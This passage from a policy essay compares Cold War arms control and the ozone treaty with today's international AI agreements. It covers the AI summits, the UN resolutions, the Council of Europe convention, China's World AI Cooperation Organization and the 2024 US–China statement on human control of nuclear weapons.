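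By then nuclear testing had become a public issue. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from an American test in 1954 had reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests in March 1958, which put pressure on Washington to do the same. But nobody knew whether compliance with a ban could be verified, so the three governments sent scientists to Geneva that summer to find out.

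The Geneva experts studied four ways of detecting an explosion: sampling the air, listening for pressure waves, recording tremors and picking up electromagnetic signals. According to Burr and Montford, the experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect any atmospheric explosion of at least one kiloton and nine in ten underground explosions of at least five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two nuclear powers did the same. This is close to the process Haas described, although these scientists were on official delegations and Pugwash had no formal part in it.

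The experts left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors. Inspection mattered because the instruments of the time could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* estimated that perhaps 100 doubtful events a year might lead to a demand for inspection. The United States asked for about 20 inspections, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three. It withdrew that offer in November 1961 and walked out of the Geneva talks two months later, after 353 meetings, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

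At the end of 1962 Khrushchev returned to his offer of two or three inspections a year. Within weeks the United States lowered its figure from between 10 and 12 to 10 and then to seven, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* recounted. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. That left the two governments two or three inspections a year apart, but they still could not agree.

Seismology only partly explains this. Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev hated the idea for the same reason. He thought even a handful of inspections could expose a military secret, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

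To get around the problem, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962 proposed automatic seismic stations in sealed boxes, which would send out data without foreigners living on Soviet soil. Moscow took up the idea, but according to a March 1963 newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, Washington treated it cautiously, as a supplement to inspections. Private conversations also caused a dispute over the number of inspections. Khrushchev told Kennedy that an American negotiator had said two to four would be enough, and Kennedy replied that the negotiator remembered saying eight to ten.

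In the summer of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on banning underground nuclear tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed on August 5, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each party could detect violations with its own instruments. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Fallout fell sharply because the superpowers complied, but they kept developing weapons through underground tests, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing.

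China never joined the test ban treaty. Kennedy had wanted a ban partly to stop or isolate China's nuclear program. His negotiator sounded out Khrushchev about joint action against the program, but Khrushchev did not respond. China saw the treaty as directed against it, tested its first bomb in 1964 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. Western writers offer Chinese officials Cold War arms control as a model, but the two superpowers designed it partly to China's disadvantage.

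### How the case against missile defense reached Moscow

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a better test of whether experts can change a rival's mind, because it rests on the counterintuitive idea that defending a country against missiles can make it less safe. If both countries can retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither has much reason to attack first. But a country that could shoot down most of the retaliating missiles might be tempted to strike first, so its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm the defense, and both would be worse off.

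Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community of scientists and strategists with creating the shared understanding behind arms control. Adler argues that leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so their expectations depended on the abstract theories and models this community supplied. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, names the strategist Thomas Schelling, McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner among those who attended a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control around 1960. In 1961 Bundy became Kennedy's national security adviser and Wiesner his science adviser, so people who had developed the ideas as academics could now apply them in government.

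Soviet scientists took longer to accept that each country should remain vulnerable. According to Evangelista and colleagues, the Americans "worked hard to persuade them" at Pugwash meetings. Paul Doty and other Americans also met Soviet colleagues in a smaller bilateral group. Jeremy Stone, later the director of the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967 but did not convince him. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting each to two defensive sites, and in 1974 they lowered the limit to one. They used satellites and other remote means to check compliance. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

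The best-known evidence from the Soviet side is a memorandum that Evangelista found in the archives of the Academy of Sciences. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, reported to the academy's leadership on the movement's first 15 years. He listed agreements that he believed came from Pugwash proposals, including the test ban, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on biological weapons and nuclear proliferation. He thought the meetings mattered because participants knew the subject well and could unofficially inform the responsible government bodies.

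Evangelista points out that Millionshchikov wrote the memorandum to justify continued state support, so it is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Pugwash (1964) had made a similar boast in its own newsletter, saying there was "little doubt" that its work had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal at the United Nations. The memorandum does show that a senior Soviet scientist expected officials to value the channel.

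Evangelista's 1999 book, *Unarmed Forces*, drew on wider material from Soviet archives. In a review of the same title, Abrams (2001) found the book's case for the scientists' influence powerful. But Abrams had helped found one of the groups the book studied, the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War.

The evidence is clearer for the 1980s. In October 1985 the physicist Evgeny Velikhov told an American colleague that the Soviet Union would let foreigners install seismometers around its main test site, according to an account in the archives of the Federation of American Scientists. A private American environmental group installed them in 1986 in partnership with the Soviet Academy. Scientists had arranged on a small scale what governments had failed to agree on in 1963, but they did so 23 years later, under a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted openness.

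Their success owed a lot to the Soviet system. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) found that after 1989 scientists were freer to promote their policies but less effective at getting them adopted. In a closed, centralized state, a few people with access to the leader could change policy. China is also centralized, but Evangelista's 2023 lecture leaves open whether Chinese scientists have such access, and whether leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment objected.

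### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. Governments adopted a general convention in Vienna in March 1985, but it did not limit CFC production.

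Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. According to Haas, an epistemic community with expertise in atmospheric science framed the issue for negotiators and identified specific policies. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their CFC production and consumption by the end of the 1990s. Governments signed it before measurements had firmly tied the Antarctic losses to chlorine, acting on a theory that most specialists accepted.

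The economics were unusually favorable to a treaty limiting CFCs. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply. DuPont, the largest, produced about a quarter, but CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. Its chemists already knew of possible substitutes, and the company expected to have some on the market in about five years if regulation created demand. American producers feared that Congress would restrict them alone, so they had reason to prefer a treaty that also bound their European competitors. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, before the main negotiations began.

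The United States also stood to benefit from acting, whatever other countries did. American officials estimated that the benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers, were worth more than a hundred times the cost. The Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to none.

China did not join the Montreal Protocol until 1991, after the parties had set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the transition. The protocol already gave those countries ten extra years to comply, and it restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. Expert argument may have helped persuade China, but joining also gave it money and time and preserved its access to trade.

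### Did the experts cause the agreements?

Researchers may have chosen cases that favor the theory. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most studies had focused narrowly on scientists and often on a single case. A scholar who starts from a treaty and looks for experts behind it will usually find some but miss the experts whom governments ignored. For example, atomic scientists sought international control of nuclear energy from 1945 on, but the American plan for it failed at the United Nations. A similar network supported nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia in the 1990s, but *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* reported that many of the programs eventually faltered.

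Haas anticipated part of this criticism. The special issue compared countries where experts were active with countries where they were not, and traced how officials' beliefs changed over time. One article, on postwar economic planning, covered a limiting case in which experts could agree only on matters removed from day-to-day politics. This is stronger evidence than a list of successes, but seven case studies cannot show how often experts fail.

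The Cuban missile crisis offers another explanation for the test ban. It frightened both governments in October 1962, and the ban followed within ten months, although the crisis did not settle the dispute over inspections. Haas accepted that leaders often seek expert help only after a shock, but argued that experts then influence what those leaders do. The test ban fits his argument fairly well. The Geneva experts had established in 1958 that atmospheric tests were easy to detect, and in 1959, 1961 and 1962 the United States had already proposed a ban that left out underground tests. The earlier technical work helps explain what the governments agreed on in 1963, even if the crisis helps explain why they acted then.

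The most serious doubt is whether experts only supply reasons for what states already want. Kennedy wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and Khrushchev worried about a West German bomb. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles and had good reason to stop a race in missile defense, where American technology was ahead. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that scholars had built dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced Soviet policy but only a few basic accounts of its material incentives. If scholars haven't measured the economic pressure properly, they can't tell how much ideas influenced the policy.

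Haas conceded that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame. But he argued that these experts may still push policy toward goals the leaders did not start with, and that leaders often don't know where their interests lie.

That reply is strongest for ozone, because without chemists nobody would have known there was a problem. It is weaker for the ABM Treaty, where both Soviet thinking and the military balance changed. For the test ban, experts mainly helped work out which rules governments could check. Experts did not get a government to accept a large sacrifice that it saw as against its interests in any of the three cases.

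### How AI compares

The table sets the conditions behind these agreements beside those for frontier AI.

| Condition | Nuclear testing and missile defense | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | Broad on detecting atmospheric tests; divided on underground tests and missile defense | Broad on the chemistry by 1987 | Divided on how large the dangers are and how soon they will come |
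| Who holds the knowledge | Governments and their laboratories | Universities, public agencies and chemical companies | Mostly private companies |
| Commercial stakes | Small | Moderate, with substitutes on the way | Very large |
| Ease of detection | Easy in the atmosphere, hard underground | Fairly easy | Easy for large data centers, hard for what they compute |
| Time from warning to treaty | 9 years for the test ban (1954–1963) | 13 years (1974–1987) | Unknown |

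In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) addressed the first of these conditions. They described an AI policy community that appeared divided between people who worked on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worried about far more capable future systems. They warned that if the two groups quarrel in public, policymakers may treat them as rival interest groups rather than as an epistemic community. Their example was nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 between the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature, and researchers missed a chance to engage politicians in developing the technology responsibly. Stix and Maas contrasted this dispute with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on common standards for recombinant DNA research, and with the campaign against missile defense.

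Stix and Maas proposed an incompletely theorized agreement among the experts themselves, in which researchers who disagree about the future of AI would still support the same policies. They urged researchers to do this soon, before officials and companies settle on other ways of seeing the subject. This is good practical advice, but three short examples are weak evidence that unity brings influence. The arms controllers were never united. The physicist Edward Teller fought the test ban in public and lost, and other prominent scientists supported missile defense. Division did matter over underground tests. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* recounts how opponents of a ban exaggerated the Soviet Union's ability to muffle explosions in deep caverns, which helped keep those tests out of the treaty. Disagreement among AI experts about the far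 future may therefore do less damage than disagreement about whether a particular rule can work.

A bigger difference is who owns the knowledge. During the Cold War, the negotiating governments owned the weapons laboratories and could send their own specialists to Geneva. Much of the ozone evidence appeared in scientific journals. The people who know most about frontier models usually work for the companies that a treaty would restrict, and many own shares in them. Some may give honest advice against their own interests, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether these experts are what Haas calls an epistemic community or an interest group. Chinese officials may suspect American experts of speaking for their employers, and Americans may suspect Chinese experts of speaking for the state.

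Commercial stakes make an AI agreement harder still. DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell replacements to the same customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable second product. Both governments also expect AI to bring economic growth and military power. The closest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be a method that made advanced models safer with little loss of performance. A rule requiring such a method would be far easier to accept than a limit on capability, so technical safety research could help diplomacy more than the researchers intend.

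Satellites can photograph a large data center but can't show whether it is training a dangerous model, so violations of an AI agreement could be harder to detect than CFC emissions and more like underground nuclear tests. The ozone treaty shows how much easy detection helps. In 2018 atmospheric chemists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and a year later a research team traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell without foreign inspectors having to enter a factory. Without an equivalent to atmospheric monitoring for AI, the precedents favor rules about things that outsiders can observe.

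Evangelista also notes that China's economy is much stronger than the Soviet Union's was. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and in relative decline from the 1970s, so an arms race became harder for Moscow to afford. American and Chinese researchers meet far more often than their Cold War predecessors did, which makes contact easier but any single channel less distinctive.

AI experts have had less time than the chemists or the arms controllers. If the count starts in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives publicly named extinction from AI as a risk, the nine and thirteen years of the earlier cases would end in 2032 and 2036, both after 2030. But most of the delay in those cases came before governments were ready to settle. The final talks on the test ban took less than two weeks, and the Montreal Protocol took about nine months from the opening of formal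 negotiations. An AI agreement could move just as quickly once both governments wanted it, if experts had already worked out a rule that both could check.

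## Multilateral agreements on AI, with both powers and with only one

Governments have signed many AI texts since 2023, but none sets a limit on frontier models that the parties could verify each other was following. Most of this activity falls into four cases: a series of summits, two UN resolutions and the dialogue that followed them, a European human rights treaty, and an organization that China founded in Shanghai. They differ in who joined, what members must do, and what happens to members that don't comply.

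### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation, but he answered that a serious AI strategy had to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice minister of science and technology. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union.

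The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and were particularly worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China agreed on this even though they were already in dispute over chips. But the signatories promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ between countries. The declaration sets no deadlines and creates no body to monitor progress, so it would be hard to show that any signatory had broken it.

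On the summit's second day, the hosts and a smaller group of governments, mostly American allies, agreed with several AI companies on a plan for governments to help test new models for dangerous capabilities. The plan was also voluntary, but it was more specific than the declaration, and China had no part in it.

Similarly, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for when a model's risks would become severe. China took part in the ministerial meeting but did not sign the statement. The most concrete promises came from sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They said they would publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Developers in both countries therefore accepted a clearer rule than their governments had, but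 they set their own thresholds, and no outside body can enforce them.

The two powers reversed positions at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries and organizations, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, although the statement contained no regulation. He also told other countries not to make technology deals with authoritarian governments.

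The United States returned to the list of signatories a year later. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that both powers endorsed the declaration from the February summit in India, and that it came out a day later than expected. The first count was 88 signatories, which Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organizations. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) identifies the organizations as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia, an Indian government portal, later gave a total of 91 in *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

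*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists secure and trusted systems among the declaration's seven themes, alongside wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and training. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in the declaration, only voluntary initiatives such as one to pool research capabilities across borders. The declaration also affirms respect for national sovereignty. A government that had rejected global governance of AI at the UN five months earlier could therefore sign it without changing its position.

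The summits did have some practical effect. After Bletchley, governments on several continents set up institutes to test AI models. But Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that Britain and the United States renamed theirs within two years. Both dropped the word "safety" from the name, although both institutes still test models. Chesterman also notes that many people who attended the Paris meeting thought it was more of a trade show than a forum on managing AI. Governments' actions after a summit have depended far more on domestic politics than on the declarations they signed.

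### Two UN resolutions and a dialogue

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, one drafted by the United States and the other by China. The American resolution passed on March 21 with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. The Chinese resolution passed on July 1 with more than 140, including the United States.

The American resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and calls on states not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese resolution focuses on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills and infrastructure to use AI. It also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment. Chinese diplomats often use that phrase to criticize American export controls, while American diplomats often criticize China over human rights. Each government endorsed some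 language that the other could later quote against it.

The two governments could sponsor each other's resolutions without committing themselves to regulate AI, because General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations. The Assembly can bind members on internal matters such as the UN budget, but it cannot make them regulate a technology. Both resolutions also leave out military AI. The sponsorships show that in mid-2024 the two governments could be civil about AI in public and that each wanted the widest possible support for its own text, but they are weak evidence that the two agreed on anything a regulator could apply.

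Experts had more influence on what came next. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had appointed a 39-member advisory body on AI that included Yi Zeng, who co-wrote the 2020 Cambridge–Beijing paper. Its final report in September 2024 recommended, among other things, an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a global fund and a small AI office within the UN. That month governments accepted the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, but did not create the fund or the office. Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, recalls that there was no appetite for anything ambitious "and even less money".

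The Assembly settled the terms of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and the first session took place in July 2026. A second is due in New York in 2027. All UN members may take part, so the Dialogue is one of the few standing forums on AI open to both powers. Its mandate covers only civilian uses of AI, and it cannot adopt rules.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, concludes that the UN's work on AI cannot produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. The UN's scientific panel has no regulatory power either, but in February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against its proposed members.

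### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding treaty devoted to AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Japan and Canada, helped negotiate the treaty, but China did not.

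Under the text that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted, a party must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This general duty leads to several more specific ones:

- It must identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to those values, and consider whether to suspend or ban some uses.
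- People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to challenge the decision, and to complain to an authority.
- People should know when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a human, where the context calls for it.
- Each party must have an effective oversight body and report on its progress to the other parties, first within two years of joining and regularly after that.

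Private companies acting on their own behalf get lighter treatment. A party must address the risks from their use of AI, but can do so either by applying the treaty's obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". This was a compromise with American negotiators, who had pressed to leave the private sector out. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway applies the obligations to companies directly, and the EU does so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures without saying which.

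The exemptions matter most for frontier AI. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defense. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could therefore train a very powerful model and use it internally, largely outside the convention, much as it could under China's domestic rules.

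A party that breaks the convention would face little more than criticism, because the convention does not provide for inspections or sanctions. The parties meet in a conference to discuss how well it is working, and they are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

The convention is also not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and then takes effect after three to four months. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 20 countries and the EU as signatories, but only one ratification, which the EU had deposited on May 15. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification at a ministerial meeting in Moldova. It counts toward the five but not toward the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. None of the EU's 27 member countries has signed separately, so the three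 ratifications from Council members will probably have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if four more signatories had ratified in December 2026, the convention would not have taken effect until April 2027.

The Biden administration signed the treaty on the first day, but the United States has not ratified it. Ratification would require less of American AI companies than a binding treaty usually does, because the United States could choose "other appropriate measures" for them and exclude national security. The obstacle is more likely to be political, since the Trump administration has shown no interest in a European human rights treaty.

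China cannot join the convention now because it did not take part in the negotiations. The Council of Europe can invite such countries only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party agrees. China is also unlikely to want to join a treaty whose title includes democracy and the rule of law.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create it, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The 29 include China, which may be why some reports said 28.

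The number has grown since. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on July 30 and 31, from Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Yicai reported that on November 9 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson counted 38 founding members.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) names 37 of WAICO's signatories. It counts 16 in Asia, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, and 13 in Africa. Five are in Latin America and the Caribbean, of which Brazil is the largest, and three are in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). Georgia is the only one that has also signed the Council of Europe convention, so a government can evidently sign both.

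The absentees include the countries with the most advanced AI industries after China's. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, names the United States, every EU member, Japan, South Korea and Australia. India is also absent, which Hárs links to Pakistan's membership. Hárs attributes the American absence to Washington's opposition to AI regulation, but that can only be part of the reason, since the agreement does not oblige anyone to regulate AI. The United States would have little interest in joining an organization that a rival founded, hosts and aims at developing countries, whatever its rules.

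Magliveras went through the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI. Its purposes are to make AI available to all, create a "non-discriminatory" environment for its development, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal with risks. The organization is to match countries that need AI services with those that supply them, encourage open-source software, and bring members' strategies, rules and technical standards into line. A Council of all members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out.

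The members' clearest obligation is to pay an annual contribution, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. The organization may also take money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves. Members can leave with a year's notice but would still owe any unpaid dues. Magliveras mentions no penalty for a member that ignores a Council decision.

The voting rules could give the organization more influence over time. If the Council fails to reach consensus, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 founders ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. Magliveras thinks the Council might one day issue binding principles or guidelines this way, without a new treaty. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, raises the possibility that common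 standards would in practice be Chinese ones, because most members have limited technical capacity of their own.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China's was the first. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved it on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), less than four months after the signing. China's long delay over the nuclear test ban treaty therefore reflects a choice rather than slow procedure. Because only two more ratifications are needed, the Chinese organization may well exist legally before the European convention takes effect.

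Magliveras warns that early entry into force could leave the "world" organization little more than a bilateral arrangement, because with three members, two would make a quorum. Hárs notes that Guterres attended the launch events but avoided an explicit endorsement. The organization will have to show that it is useful before many hesitant countries join, as did the development banks that China helped to found when Western governments would not give up control of the existing ones.

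### Why the shared texts are weak

The table compares the main texts by membership, duties and consequences.

| Text | United States | China | What members must do | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Study risks together and make their own policies | No consequence |
| Two UN resolutions, 2024 | Led one, co-sponsored the other | Led one, co-sponsored the other | Nothing, since both are recommendations | No consequence |
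| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Work on common thresholds for severe risk | No consequence |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Promote inclusive and sustainable AI | No consequence |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Nothing concrete | No consequence |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed, not ratified | Cannot join without an invitation | Protect rights, reduce risks, provide remedies and report | Criticism and negotiation |
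| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Outside | Ratified | Pay dues and take part in the Council | Unpaid dues remain owing |

Every text that both the United States and China accepted is a political commitment at most, and neither of the two binding agreements includes both countries. None of these cases is a clear exception, but there are too few to support a firm rule.

The obvious explanation is that negotiators remove whatever either power would refuse. The United States would not accept a text that restricted its companies or its chip policy, and China would not accept one that judged its political system, so the remaining language requires no concessions from either. The two summits that produced more specific plans, Bletchley and Seoul, fit this explanation because the governments that agreed on testing or thresholds there did so without China.

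The United States and China have both signed a text only when its language was weak, but weak language has not always been enough. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which was as weak as the others. American participation has followed the administration and its attitude at the time more closely than the strength of the text. Biden's officials signed a binding convention and co-sponsored a Chinese resolution, while Trump's officials rejected the Paris statement but accepted an equally harmless one in New Delhi.

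If either government joined the other side's institution, it would also be endorsing its rival's account of what AI governance is for. The Council of Europe built its convention on human rights and democracy. Hárs observes that the statements about China's organization did not discuss human rights, apart from references to the safe use of AI. A rule on a narrow technical subject would not require that endorsement, but neither institution began with such a rule.

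The voluntary Seoul thresholds demand more of frontier developers, if they take their own promises seriously, than either binding treaty does. The European convention exempts most laboratory work, and the Chinese-led agreement contains no safety standard. No multilateral text on AI, binding or not, yet limits what a frontier developer may build.

Some older treaties are partial exceptions to the pattern, because they can give legal force to technical rules that mention AI. The United States and China both belong to a 1998 UN agreement on vehicle regulations, under which governments have worked on a global regulation for automated driving. A country that votes for such a regulation must put it through its domestic rule-making process, but may still decide not to adopt it.

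The World Trade Organization (WTO) provides another route. Its members, which include both powers, must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. American and Chinese experts already write AI standards together in the International Organization for Standardization. A voluntary standard for managing AI risks, for example, could therefore gain some legal weight in both countries without an AI treaty. The obligation would be hard to enforce because it has a security exception and the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019. These routes suit cars and commercial software but are unlikely to cover the most capable models, which both governments treat as a security matter.

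### Can partial agreements grow?

Chesterman's essay reviews *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, a 2025 book by Matthijs Maas, who also co-wrote the proposal for an incompletely theorized agreement among AI experts. Maas sees global AI governance as a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy. He thinks such a system has advantages because different bodies can experiment and learn from one another, and because a world with many centers of power may accept several institutions more readily than one.

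Chesterman finds this "very glass-half full". The essay describes a system that is fragmented, mostly non-binding and unrepresentative. In 2024 the UN's advisory body found that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the leading AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. Academics have proposed AI versions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN climate panel and CERN, the European physics laboratory, but states showed little interest in paying for any of them.

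Chesterman gives two reasons to doubt that something more unified will follow soon. The first, which the Chatham House report also gave, is that major new institutions usually need a crisis, such as the world wars that led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. The second is that private companies make most of the important decisions about frontier AI, such as what to build and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact, states committed to making their laws comply with human rights obligations, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

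The natural conclusion from Chesterman's work is that only partial regimes will be available before 2030 if no crisis occurs, though Chesterman does not go that far. Chesterman worries most about the absence of red lines, especially against AI that people could neither control nor contain. Overlapping bodies can leave this gap open indefinitely, because each can reasonably regard it as another's job.

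The more hopeful view is that modest agreements can lead to stronger ones. Chesterman cites the human rights norms of the twentieth century, which began with many participants and shallow commitments and deepened slowly. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, but the two binding covenants that followed did not take effect until 1976. The trading system grew in membership as well as depth. The GATT began in 1948 with 23 participants, and China joined its successor, the WTO, in 2001 after 15 years of negotiation.

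The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, draws on 714 policy documents from the UN, the WTO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and NATO. It recommends building up from specific fields, arguing that practical results in one field at a time will achieve more than seeking agreement on broad principles. This advice fits the evidence that general principles have committed the two powers to very little. But China belongs to neither the OECD nor NATO, so agreement within those bodies does not show what Beijing would accept.

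The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime is the closest precedent for the European AI convention, and it supports both views. It opened for signature in 2001 and also needed five ratifications, including three from Council members, to take effect. It took effect in 2004, the United States ratified it in 2006, and about 80 countries have now joined. So a partial regime did grow far beyond Europe, but China and Russia never joined it. Russia campaigned for a separate UN convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. China signed that convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not.

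After more than two decades, each power had a cybercrime treaty it liked, but they shared no binding one. The same could easily happen with AI. Once they are in force, the European convention will have a regular conference of its parties, and the Shanghai organization will have a Council that can vote. Both will be able to add members and adopt further texts. If they succeed, they could become harder to merge, because companies and officials will have adapted to different rules.

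The ozone treaty avoided this outcome because its fund and trade restrictions gave latecomers a reason to join the one agreement that existed. An AI agreement could offer its own benefits, such as access to advanced chips or safety test results. The United States and its allies control most of the advanced chip supply, and for now Washington uses that control mainly to hold China back.

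## Human control of weapons: the 2024 nuclear statement and the talks on autonomous weapons

The 2024 UN resolutions don't cover military AI, and the European convention leaves out national defense. Governments discuss AI in weapons separately, in a UN forum on conventional arms, at a series of summits and in meetings between the American and Chinese presidents. Nuclear weapons look like the easiest place to start, since no government has said it wants a machine to decide whether to use them. The United States and China still needed about a year of negotiation to agree on one sentence about them.

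### One sentence in Lima

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their governments published separate summaries of the meeting instead of a joint document, and the newsletter Pekingnology printed both in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. The nuclear sentence is almost identical in both, but only the American summary adds a line about developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". Neither summary records a signature, although Werbach later wrote that the presidents had "signed an agreement".

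Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had suggested in June 2023 that nuclear powers keep a human "in the loop" for command and control, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. American officials hoped for progress when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, that November, but Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* recounts that the two governments did not set up formal talks on the subject. The United States asked again, publicly, in May 2024, as Asia Financial reported in *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms*. Sullivan wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate, but in a television interview, PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), he said nearly a year. The figures probably differ because one counts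 from before Woodside and the other from after it.

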